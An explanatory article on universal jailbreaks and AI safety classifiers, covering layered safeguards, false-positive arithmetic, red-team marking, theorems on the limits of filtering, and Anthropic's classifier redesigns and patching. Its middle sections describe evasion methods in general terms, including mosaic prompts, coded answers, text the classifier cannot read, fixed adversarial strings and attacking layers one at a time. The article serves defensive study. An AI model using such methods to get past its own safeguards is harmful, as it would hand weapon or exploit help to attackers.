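# Universal jailbreaks that evade safety classifiers, and the choice between patching and rebuilding safeguards

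## What a universal jailbreak is, and how safeguards are layered

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop people from using the system for serious harm. Developers of large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, want these models to help a student with chemistry homework but refuse to help someone make a nerve agent. Someone using a jailbreak phrases or formats the nerve agent request so that the model answers anyway. Some writers say "bypass" instead, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

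A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of blocked requests, including requests its inventor never tried. Anyone who has one can reuse it, and so in effect has the model without its safeguards. Nobody knows how to rule such methods out. Davies (2025) reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had broken every model it had tried to. So developers repeatedly have to decide whether to block the method someone has just found or change the design that let it through.

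### Three grades of jailbreak

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. It drew up the grades for the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, but they fit any subject. A publisher's chatbot, for example, might be barred from revealing the plots of unpublished novels. The publisher might also block most questions about earlier volumes in the same series, which anyone can buy. Those extra blocked questions are a safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

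A minor jailbreak gets only content in the margin, such as a summary of a novel that is already in the shops. A narrow harmful jailbreak might use odd phrasing that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in one unpublished book but fails on every other title. Anthropic rates the typical narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because its narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak works on all the unpublished books.

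In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. "Dual use" means that the same knowledge or task serves both defenders and attackers. For example, a penetration tester working under contract may write the same exploits as a criminal. Whether a jailbreak counts as minor or as narrow and harmful therefore depends on where the developer has drawn the line between low and high risk, and the developer usually does the grading.

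### Universal across what?

Researchers and officials use "universal" for three different things, which makes their claims hard to compare.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The paper's domain is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A method that got answers to every question about nerve agents but none about computer viruses would still be universal under this definition.

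The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". The UK government, announcing the same report, described them more loosely as a general way round a model's safety rules. In practice, the difficulty of jailbreaking a model varies widely between fields. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics, because companies put most of their effort into guarding a few subjects. A method found in ten minutes may therefore work on a dozen lightly guarded topics but not on biology. The Institute does not keep to its own wide definition. Its best-known measurement, a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to break one model compared with another released six months earlier,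 is based only on attacks in biology.

A jailbreak can also be broad in the sense that it works on different companies' models, which researchers more often call transfer. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zou and others whose title calls its attacks "universal and transferable", naming the two properties separately. Success against one company's model is little guide to success against another's. Davies put the time to jailbreak the latest models at anything from 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. A procedure for finding jailbreaks might still work on different companies' models even if the jailbreaks it finds do not transfer. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this general kind, which generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

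Of the three, breadth within one field is what Anthropic builds its tests around.

### Why breadth matters

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues list the conditions a language model would have to meet to give a non-expert substantial help. Its answers must be reliable, since a novice cannot check them. They must cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, and they must be specific enough to act on rather than general knowledge.

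The same paper quantifies this with a simple model. A project has *N* independent steps, all of which must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unguarded model would give, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half detail at every step, based on the results of the most successful tester who had attacked their guarded system. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing the project is 0.77 to the power of *N*.

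The table works this out, and adds the case of an attacker whose narrow jailbreak yields one full answer and nothing else.

| Steps in the project | Unguarded model | Guarded model, best tester | One full answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | about 2 in a trillion |
| 50 | 8% | about 2 in a million | practically nil |

On a single question, the narrow jailbreak works as well as if there were no safeguards, but it is useless over ten steps. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the safeguards give a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Multiplying the averages, as the table does, gives about 36,000-fold.

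They call the model illustrative, and it should be treated as no more than an illustration. Real steps depend on one another, and people recover from mistakes by asking again. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker without help succeeds at each step only 5% of the time. At 50%, which might suit someone with training, the ten-step project succeeds about once in 500 tries. That is still far below 60%, so the general conclusion holds, although the odds are no longer measured in trillions. An attacker can also combine several narrow jailbreaks, and then their total coverage matters.

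The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where a single answer can be enough to cause damage. Anthropic's follow-up post acknowledges that a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software may call for an urgent response, even if the technique that uncovered it is narrow or unreliable.

Anthropic's policy on weapons gives priority to stopping universal jailbreaks. Its "ASL-3" safeguards are a tier of protection for models that might help a novice towards a CBRN weapon. When Anthropic announced that it was activating them, it said that the deployment measures do not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks" or to stop people extracting single facts that are commonly available. The document collection AI for Less Suffering reproduces this passage.

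### One request through the stack

Developers use several layers of safeguards, together called the safeguard stack, to limit misuse of a model once the public can use it. Suppose someone has a jailbreak and wants to use it to ask the model how to produce a banned chemical agent.

Access rules apply before the person types anything. They determine who can use which model, and with which safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is limited to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work, so a member of the public cannot send the question to it.

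When someone sends the question to a public model, an input classifier checks it. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it protects, that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Some developers use two in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement, in which a fast filter checks only whether the content relates to biology, and a second check that takes more compute runs if it does.

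If the input classifier misses the question, the model may still refuse to answer, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training stops most people who ask plainly but is much less effective against practised attackers. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model with refusal training and no classifiers refused only 14% of the jailbreak attempts.

An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is generated. The version that Sharma and colleagues built produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as a score is too high. A late block is partly a failure because the user has already seen the text generated before it.

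Later review, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, takes place after the conversation ends. It looks for patterns that are invisible in one exchange, such as many similar requests spread over several accounts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research paper, describes a basic version in which the developer watches for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigates them more carefully. Account enforcement can follow, in which the developer restricts or closes the account. The attacker then has to start again from a new one, even though the jailbreak still works.

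Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards lists further measures for repairing these layers: a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report jailbreaks), threat intelligence and rapid response. Academic work tends to have a narrower scope. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages, from training through input checks to output checks. All six operate within the model or a single exchange, and none covers accounts or access.

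Layering safeguards is usually called defence in depth. In the overview that accompanies its scaling policy, Anthropic describes four main layers, each designed to catch misuse that got past the ones before it. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail on different attacks, so the number of layers is a poor measure of protection. If two classifiers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second classifier adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an extreme example from tests on small, older open models, where one filter at one setting blocked every prompt of one attack type and none of another.

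Most of these safeguards are also lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer without classifiers, logs or accounts, and can alter the weights to undo the refusal training. Davies saw much less progress on safeguarding these models than on safeguarding those that companies keep on their own servers.

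### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier gives a piece of text a score, which can be read as an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. With a threshold of 0.8, the system blocks a request that scores 0.83 and allows one that scores 0.79. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. A safety margin like the one Anthropic set for Fable 5 deliberately accepts more false positives in order to catch more harmful requests.

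Developers often decide how many false positives they will tolerate before setting a classifier's thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

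When harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier would wrongly block about 10,000 harmless requests and catch at most 100 harmful ones. Even if it caught all 100, about 99 of every 100 blocks would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system on real traffic. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would still block about 5,000 harmless requests in this example.

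This is why a single block is poor grounds for closing someone's account. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but weaker than they seem, because false alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in wrongful refusals more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a working chemist may trip the classifier every week. The same arithmetic is a reason to use two classifiers in a row. If the first passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one instead of blocking them, its false alarms use computing time but the user never notices them.

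### How testers decide that a jailbreak is universal

No one can try a jailbreak on every forbidden question, so testers use a sample. In red-teaming, developers pay outsiders to attack the system and give them a fixed list of questions that the safeguards should block. The red-teamer has to find one method that gets useful answers to every question on the list. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions, all on CBRN topics.

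To judge whether a red-teamer's answer was useful, Sharma and colleagues first put each question to a model without safeguards and used its answers to generate a rubric, a list of the key points a detailed answer would contain. A second AI system then marked the red-teamer's answer against the rubric, and the answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. If the unguarded model averaged ten of twelve points, five were enough. The comparison is needed because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreak methods on a Claude model that normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, and its accuracy fell to 32% under one and 49% under the other.

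A participant can get a model to answer every question in a test without having a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's public trial in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic accepted only one of their methods as universal. It called another borderline because the participant had fed the model parts of one answer and substantially reworked the prompt for some of the other questions. The remaining two methods did not meet the contest's criteria.

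The headline result depends heavily on the pass mark. Cunningham and colleagues also use eight questions, and call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeds on more than five. They report that nobody found a universal jailbreak against their final system, meaning that no attack succeeded on all eight. But a footnote in their paper describes universal jailbreaks as strategies that work on "a majority of target queries". By that definition, a high-risk vulnerability that succeeded on six of the eight questions would also be a universal jailbreak.

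The marking has its own weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red-teamers had mostly exploited the rubric, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that gained points for their length. Those results make the safeguards look worse than they are. The feedback does too, because red-teamers learned which answers had passed, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. A short list of questions can also mislead, because a method tuned to eight known questions may fail on a ninth. The choice of questions matters as well. In the ten-question test, only four reports included a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest.

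### Patching and rebuilding

When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can patch the safeguards or rebuild them. A patch blocks the known jailbreak without changing the design of the safeguard stack. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in ordinary coding work.

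A rebuild changes what the safeguards examine, how the layers fit together or who gets access, in order to close off a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's early system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and neither examined the whole conversation. With the publisher's chatbot, the answer "the gardener" looks harmless to a classifier that reads only answers, but it gives away the plot when read with the question "who did it?". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

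A change is a rebuild if it alters the design of the safeguards and a patch if it doesn't, regardless of how many prompts it stops. Retraining an existing classifier on new examples is a patch, even if the classifier then also catches some related jailbreaks. Moving a dangerous capability behind vetted access alters the design, so it is a rebuild even if no classifier changes.

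## Why one method can defeat a classifier across many requests

The choice between patching and rebuilding a classifier after a jailbreak depends on why the classifier missed the requests. Sometimes it has a gap in one subject, such as a chemical whose name never appeared in its training examples, and a jailbreak that relies on that gap works only on that subject. A universal jailbreak relies on a weakness that has little to do with the subject of the request. The way developers build and layer classifiers leaves five such weaknesses.

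### The classifier sees only part of the exchange

A classifier that reads only answers can't detect that "the gardener" gives away the plot of a novel, because it doesn't see the question, and more training on answers won't fix this. A method that exploits this weakness works whether the question is about a nerve agent or a bacterium. Classifiers that read only requests don't see the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised requests became recognisable as harmful only after the model had begun to answer. Their exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities.

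An exchange classifier still evaluates each conversation separately. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted answers in separate conversations and combines them into something the filter would have blocked. A reader of the publisher's chatbot might learn in one conversation which characters own a boat, and in another who was away from the house on a certain night. Neither answer names the murderer, but the reader can identify them by combining the two.

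Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know in advance which parts to ask for and how they fit together. An experienced programmer may well know that about software, but a novice who wants to make a weapon mostly doesn't, and is asking the model for that knowledge.

### The classifier understands less than the model

A classifier runs on every request, so developers make it much cheaper to run than the model it protects. Anthropic, for example, has guarded its large Claude Opus 4 with classifiers trained from Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give a reason besides cost for a filter to be less capable than the model. A developer who could trust an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model, and one who couldn't trust it would need a second filter to check the first.

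Because of this difference in ability, the model can understand some text that the classifier can't. Suppose the publisher's chatbot reads Welsh and its classifier knows only English. A question in Welsh about any of the unpublished novels reaches the model, because the classifier can't understand it. The publisher could patch this by teaching the classifier Welsh, but the model probably has other abilities that the classifier lacks. The publisher could also block everything the classifier can't read, but that would block every honest Welsh speaker too. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports this kind of gap in deployed commercial systems.

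One way to narrow the gap is an activation probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and takes the model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The probe builds on the model's own processing of the request, so it doesn't need to process the text separately.

### The method exploits how the classifier reads

A classifier usually applies the same test to every subject. It turns the whole text into a score, which can depend on wording, layout and length as well as subject. A change of form that lowers the score for one request may therefore lower it for others. Suppose a classifier blocks text that scores above 0.8, and requests about three different nerve agents score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. A way of writing that lowers each score by 0.2 would get all three past the classifier, and an attacker could find it without knowing any chemistry.

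*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* directly measured this effect on Vicuna, a small, older open model, by attaching one fixed string of characters to 100 different harmful requests. With no added safeguards, the string raised the rate of harmful answers from 7% to 32%. An activation probe blocked 89% of the plain requests but only 22% with the string attached. When an automated search wrote a separate prompt for each request, the probe blocked none of them.

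The string did not defeat other classifiers in the same experiment. A guard model, which is a language model trained to judge text against a safety policy, blocked 98% of the requests with or without the string. On a second model, Llama 2, the probe blocked 94% of requests without the string and 93% with it. So a method can work well across subjects, but only against classifiers that share the weakness.

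Published tests of the classifiers that large developers use cover whether one method works across many questions within a single field. Anthropic's red-teamers worked only on CBRN questions. A method that got answers to all of them worked across different weapons questions, but the tests couldn't show whether it would also have worked on questions about computer viruses.

### The layers miss the same attacks

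Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (5% of 5%) get past both, or 2,500 in a million. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 5% get past both, or 50,000 in a million.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If the layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is

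*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both miss rates at 5%, this comes to 0.25% plus *ρ* times 4.75%. The table shows the result for four correlations. The two middle correlations are medians that Yang (2026) measured on real pairs of checks in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

| Correlation between the misses | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
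| 0.014 (a set of rules and an AI judge) | 0.32% |
| 0.43 (two AI judges) | 2.3% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% |

Yang studied checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, rather than on chat answers. He tested a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

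A layer's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules missed fewer actions on their own, but they caught the same actions as before among those that groups of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 banned patterns missed 86% of the actions but still caught a few that three judges had let through.

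Some attacks are harder to catch than others, and this alone makes layers fail together. Layers trained on similar examples may also have similar blind spots, but the evidence doesn't single out shared training data as the cause. Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges to difficulty, depending on how he measured it. In the experiments on Vicuna, no pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together with no safeguard present. A layer's input also seems to matter at least as much as its training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and two external classifiers on data from the same source, and the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifiers' errors than the two classifiers' errors did with each other.

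Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checks, and he warns against treating his figures as a measure of protection against someone who is. An attacker can look for attacks that every layer misses, or defeat the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) defeated them one at a time, and succeeded in 71% of cases against layers that had completely stopped a leading existing attack.

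### Harmful and harmless requests overlap

A threshold works only if harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones. In dual-use fields, the same request can come from people with harmful or harmless aims. Suppose a service receives 1,000 identically worded requests to write an exploit for a known software flaw, 990 from security staff and ten from criminals. A classifier that reads only the text gives them all the same score, so any threshold blocks either all 1,000 or none. A larger or better trained classifier couldn't separate them either, because both groups send the same text.

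Real requests overlap less than this, so a good classifier can separate some of them. But because they still overlap, an attacker can pose as a defender for every request in the field, and the classifier can't check the claim. The developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the user is, and this need became a central difficulty in the dispute over Fable 5.

Blocking the whole overlap is safe only if refusals do no harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that refusals can do harm, because the blocked material may include a warning or remedy that someone needed. A security team that can't get a working exploit may not realise how urgently it has to fix the flaw.

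### What the theorems on filtering prove

Several researchers have proved that no filter, however good, can remove these weaknesses entirely, but their proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

Some of the results come from the theory of computation, where a question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Whether a program will ever do something harmful is undecidable, and Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can reliably classify programs by their behaviour. Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect filter, which blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted, exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so a perfect filter for it exists. For an undecidable rule, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a filter that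 never lets anything forbidden through blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

Real models don't meet the condition because their outputs have a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if it is only an enormous list marking each output as allowed or blocked. The theorem doesn't provide a method for building one or an estimate of the resources required.

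A second result from Glukhov and colleagues holds for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow instructions to disguise its answer with any reversible code, that the user may know a code the filter doesn't, and that a disguised forbidden answer still counts as forbidden. Under some code, a harmless sentence about the weather from the publisher's chatbot stands for the name of the murderer. A filter that sees only the sentence can't rule this out, and the same is true of every other sentence. The filter would have to block everything to be certain of stopping the name, and if it can't do that, it has to let everything through.

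This result applies to filters that read only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to filters that read the input and output together, and that they didn't consider methods based on a model's internal signals. The result therefore doesn't cover exchange classifiers or activation probes, although mosaic prompts remain a problem for both. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated encoding instructions, so the assumption of perfect disguise is only partly realistic.

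Ball and colleagues base their proof on the filter having less computing power than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of work. In the standard version, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*. The key to the message is the remainder when a number *r*, squared *t* times in a row, is divided by *n*. The sender can use the primes to take a shortcut, but cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the *t* squarings one after another, even with extra processors. If the model has enough computing power to do *t* squarings but the filter doesn't, only the model can read the message.

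From this they derive their main theorem. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a language model that acts on them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The theorem allows the filter to be trained using the model beforehand, but not to access the model's internals. Another theorem covers filters on outputs, even those that run for longer than the model. It defines harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to, as when nobody can tell what a complicated business plan will lead to until someone carries it out. They conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, by which they mean that external filters alone can't make a model safe.

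The words "there is a language model" limit the main theorem considerably. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Greg Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that the theorem doesn't show that a given deployed model, honestly trained, can be jailbroken. It also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond the mathematics by extending the result to any filter-based system and any future technology.

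Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked artificial in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. This history is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning about stand-alone filters that use little compute, but it is weak evidence of how often or how easily anyone will get past a particular safeguard stack.

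### Worst cases and actual costs

An impossibility theorem establishes that some input defeats the filter, but not how long an attacker would take to find it, which a developer also needs to know.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem concerns the number of outputs that a filter gets wrong, and even infinitely many errors can make up a tiny share of what people actually ask. They show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of outputs as one likes, but this doesn't mean that anyone can find that filter.

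However, a low average error does not protect against someone who searches for the errors. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss from one use of a model as at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*, where *α* is the chance that the user is an attacker, *σ* is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and *λ* is the least damage such an output does. Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attacker in ten succeeds, and each success does 10 million dollars of damage. The expected loss is then 10 dollars per use, even if the filter almost never errs on ordinary traffic. If only one attacker in 1,000 succeeds, the expected loss falls to 10 cents. No theorem rules out that reduction, and developers usually pursue it by making success so slow and expensive that most attackers give up.

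There is evidence that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find. The AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold rise in the expert time required between two models. In tests at their own company, Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found about 19 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts against the oldest of four systems and about five per million against the newest. The search times are less encouraging, since the one universal jailbreak against an intermediate version took 100 hours to find, while the only serious vulnerability in the newest took 30. With so few finds, a single lucky or skilled tester can change the figure greatly, and automated attacks like the AI Security Institute's may reduce the effort required again.

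Universal jailbreaks also save attackers time, because one discovery can be reused across many questions. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find works out at 30 hours per answer if it is used once, but under two minutes per answer if it is used for 1,000 questions. Making jailbreaks harder to find is therefore only part of the defence. The developer can also make each later use harder by noticing the pattern, closing the accounts and blocking the method before the attacker has obtained many answers.

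Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar position from their own impossibility results. They want developers to treat filtering as a computer security problem, where defenders don't expect a perfect detector and also rely on access controls and user monitoring. Amer and colleagues want policies to state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce certain outputs.

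They also identify a case where perfect enforcement is possible. If the harm is an action that an AI agent takes, such as sending a file or running a command, a monitor that sees and can stop every action can block exactly the forbidden ones, provided the developer can list them in advance. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything from the text of a program. This doesn't help with written instructions for a weapon, because the harmful actions take place outside the developer's system.

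## Anthropic's classifiers and their redesign, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published two generations of classifiers that block help with weapons, and test results for each. After patching some weaknesses in the first generation, it redesigned the classifiers. The first step of the redesign made them harder to get past but increased the compute needed to run them, and later steps cut that compute to a small fraction of the original amount.

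### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic trained its classifiers on a large number of examples, most of which it generated with language models. It began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. In the chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues describe, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals.

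A model without refusal training then wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new ones. It also added harmless requests from contractors. A developer can extend the classifier to a new subject by adding rules and generating more examples.

The rules about allowed content help keep false positives down. If the publisher's rules only banned the plots of unpublished novels, its classifier might learn to block all talk of plots. A rule that allows reviews of published novels produces training examples of plot discussion that the classifier should allow.

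The output classifier checks each answer while the model is still writing it, so Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. In live use, a single high score ends the answer. To match this, they gradually shifted the training loss from each token's separate score to the highest score so far.

Anthropic trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier didn't see the request and couldn't interpret a coded answer without it. If the input classifier missed such a request, the output classifier was unlikely to catch the answer. The 2026 redesign was largely a response to this weakness.

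### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic first tested a prototype that was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 people who actively took part spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000".

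Participants submitted 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail instead of half, no report had more than five passing answers, and no participant had passing answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

One report that looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a software error. The output classifier worked, but the code around it did not act in time, so participants received up to 128 tokens of an answer after it had been flagged. Cunningham and colleagues later found that bugs of this kind can work as jailbreaks, and they listed reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement.

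Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training alone, 2% once they added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is low, probably because many red-teamers had softened the questions to get them past the classifiers.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which would have made it unusable as a product. A system that refused everything would also have passed the test, so the result shows that classifiers can resist skilled attackers for thousands of hours, but leaves open whether they can do so while still answering ordinary questions.

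### The fall from 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic built a version of the classifiers that used less compute, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It greatly expanded the rules on allowed content, reset the thresholds and limited the classifiers to chemical weapons. It then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on Claude. Anthropic reports that 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

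Sharma and colleagues tested only prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so the 86% doesn't mean that most jailbreak attempts worked on Claude at the time. The 4.4% comes from a different system from the prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks, and that system had faced only automated attacks at that point.

The new version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), an increase that was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the wider set of rules covering all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Guarding more subjects therefore seems to cause more wrongful refusals.

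### The public challenge

In the public trial of February 2025, people had a week to attack a version of this system, using eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four people passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

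Anthropic gives the number of participants as 339, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who got past the classifiers on the first question. The share of everyone who tried that passed the full test was therefore probably lower than four in 339.

The same report estimates that the fastest of the four successes took 33 hours of work and that the average was 50 hours. Transferring the methods from one question to the next also took effort. Participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and they had needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic marker on the sixth.

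A universal jailbreak therefore saves an attacker less time than it would if it worked on new questions without adjustment. If each new question takes three hours of adjustment, 1,000 answers take about 3,000 hours, and discovering the jailbreak is a small part of the total time. Three hours may be too high as a general estimate, because the eighth question may have been unusually hard.

The successful answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's. On the sixth question, for example, they averaged 6.0 points against the unguarded model's 9.6, but on the second they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't show how much more detail participants could have got by continuing.

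A separate trial in the same report gives better evidence on that point. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology, in three groups of eight, to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, one had an unguarded model, and one had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though technical problems had given it an extra day. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With such small groups, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would give the same result.

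### Release and quick patches

Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but couldn't rule it out. These classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives, so the challenge results may overstate how well the released system resisted attack.

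By then Anthropic had a standard way to patch its classifiers. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. To test the method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split them by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of prompts in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

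The patch raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggests adding harmless advanced biology examples to the training data as a remedy. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because the later prompts came from the same programme as the earlier ones, and many were presumably refinements of attacks that the classifier had just been trained to recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of retraining helps less against jailbreaks unlike those in the training data.

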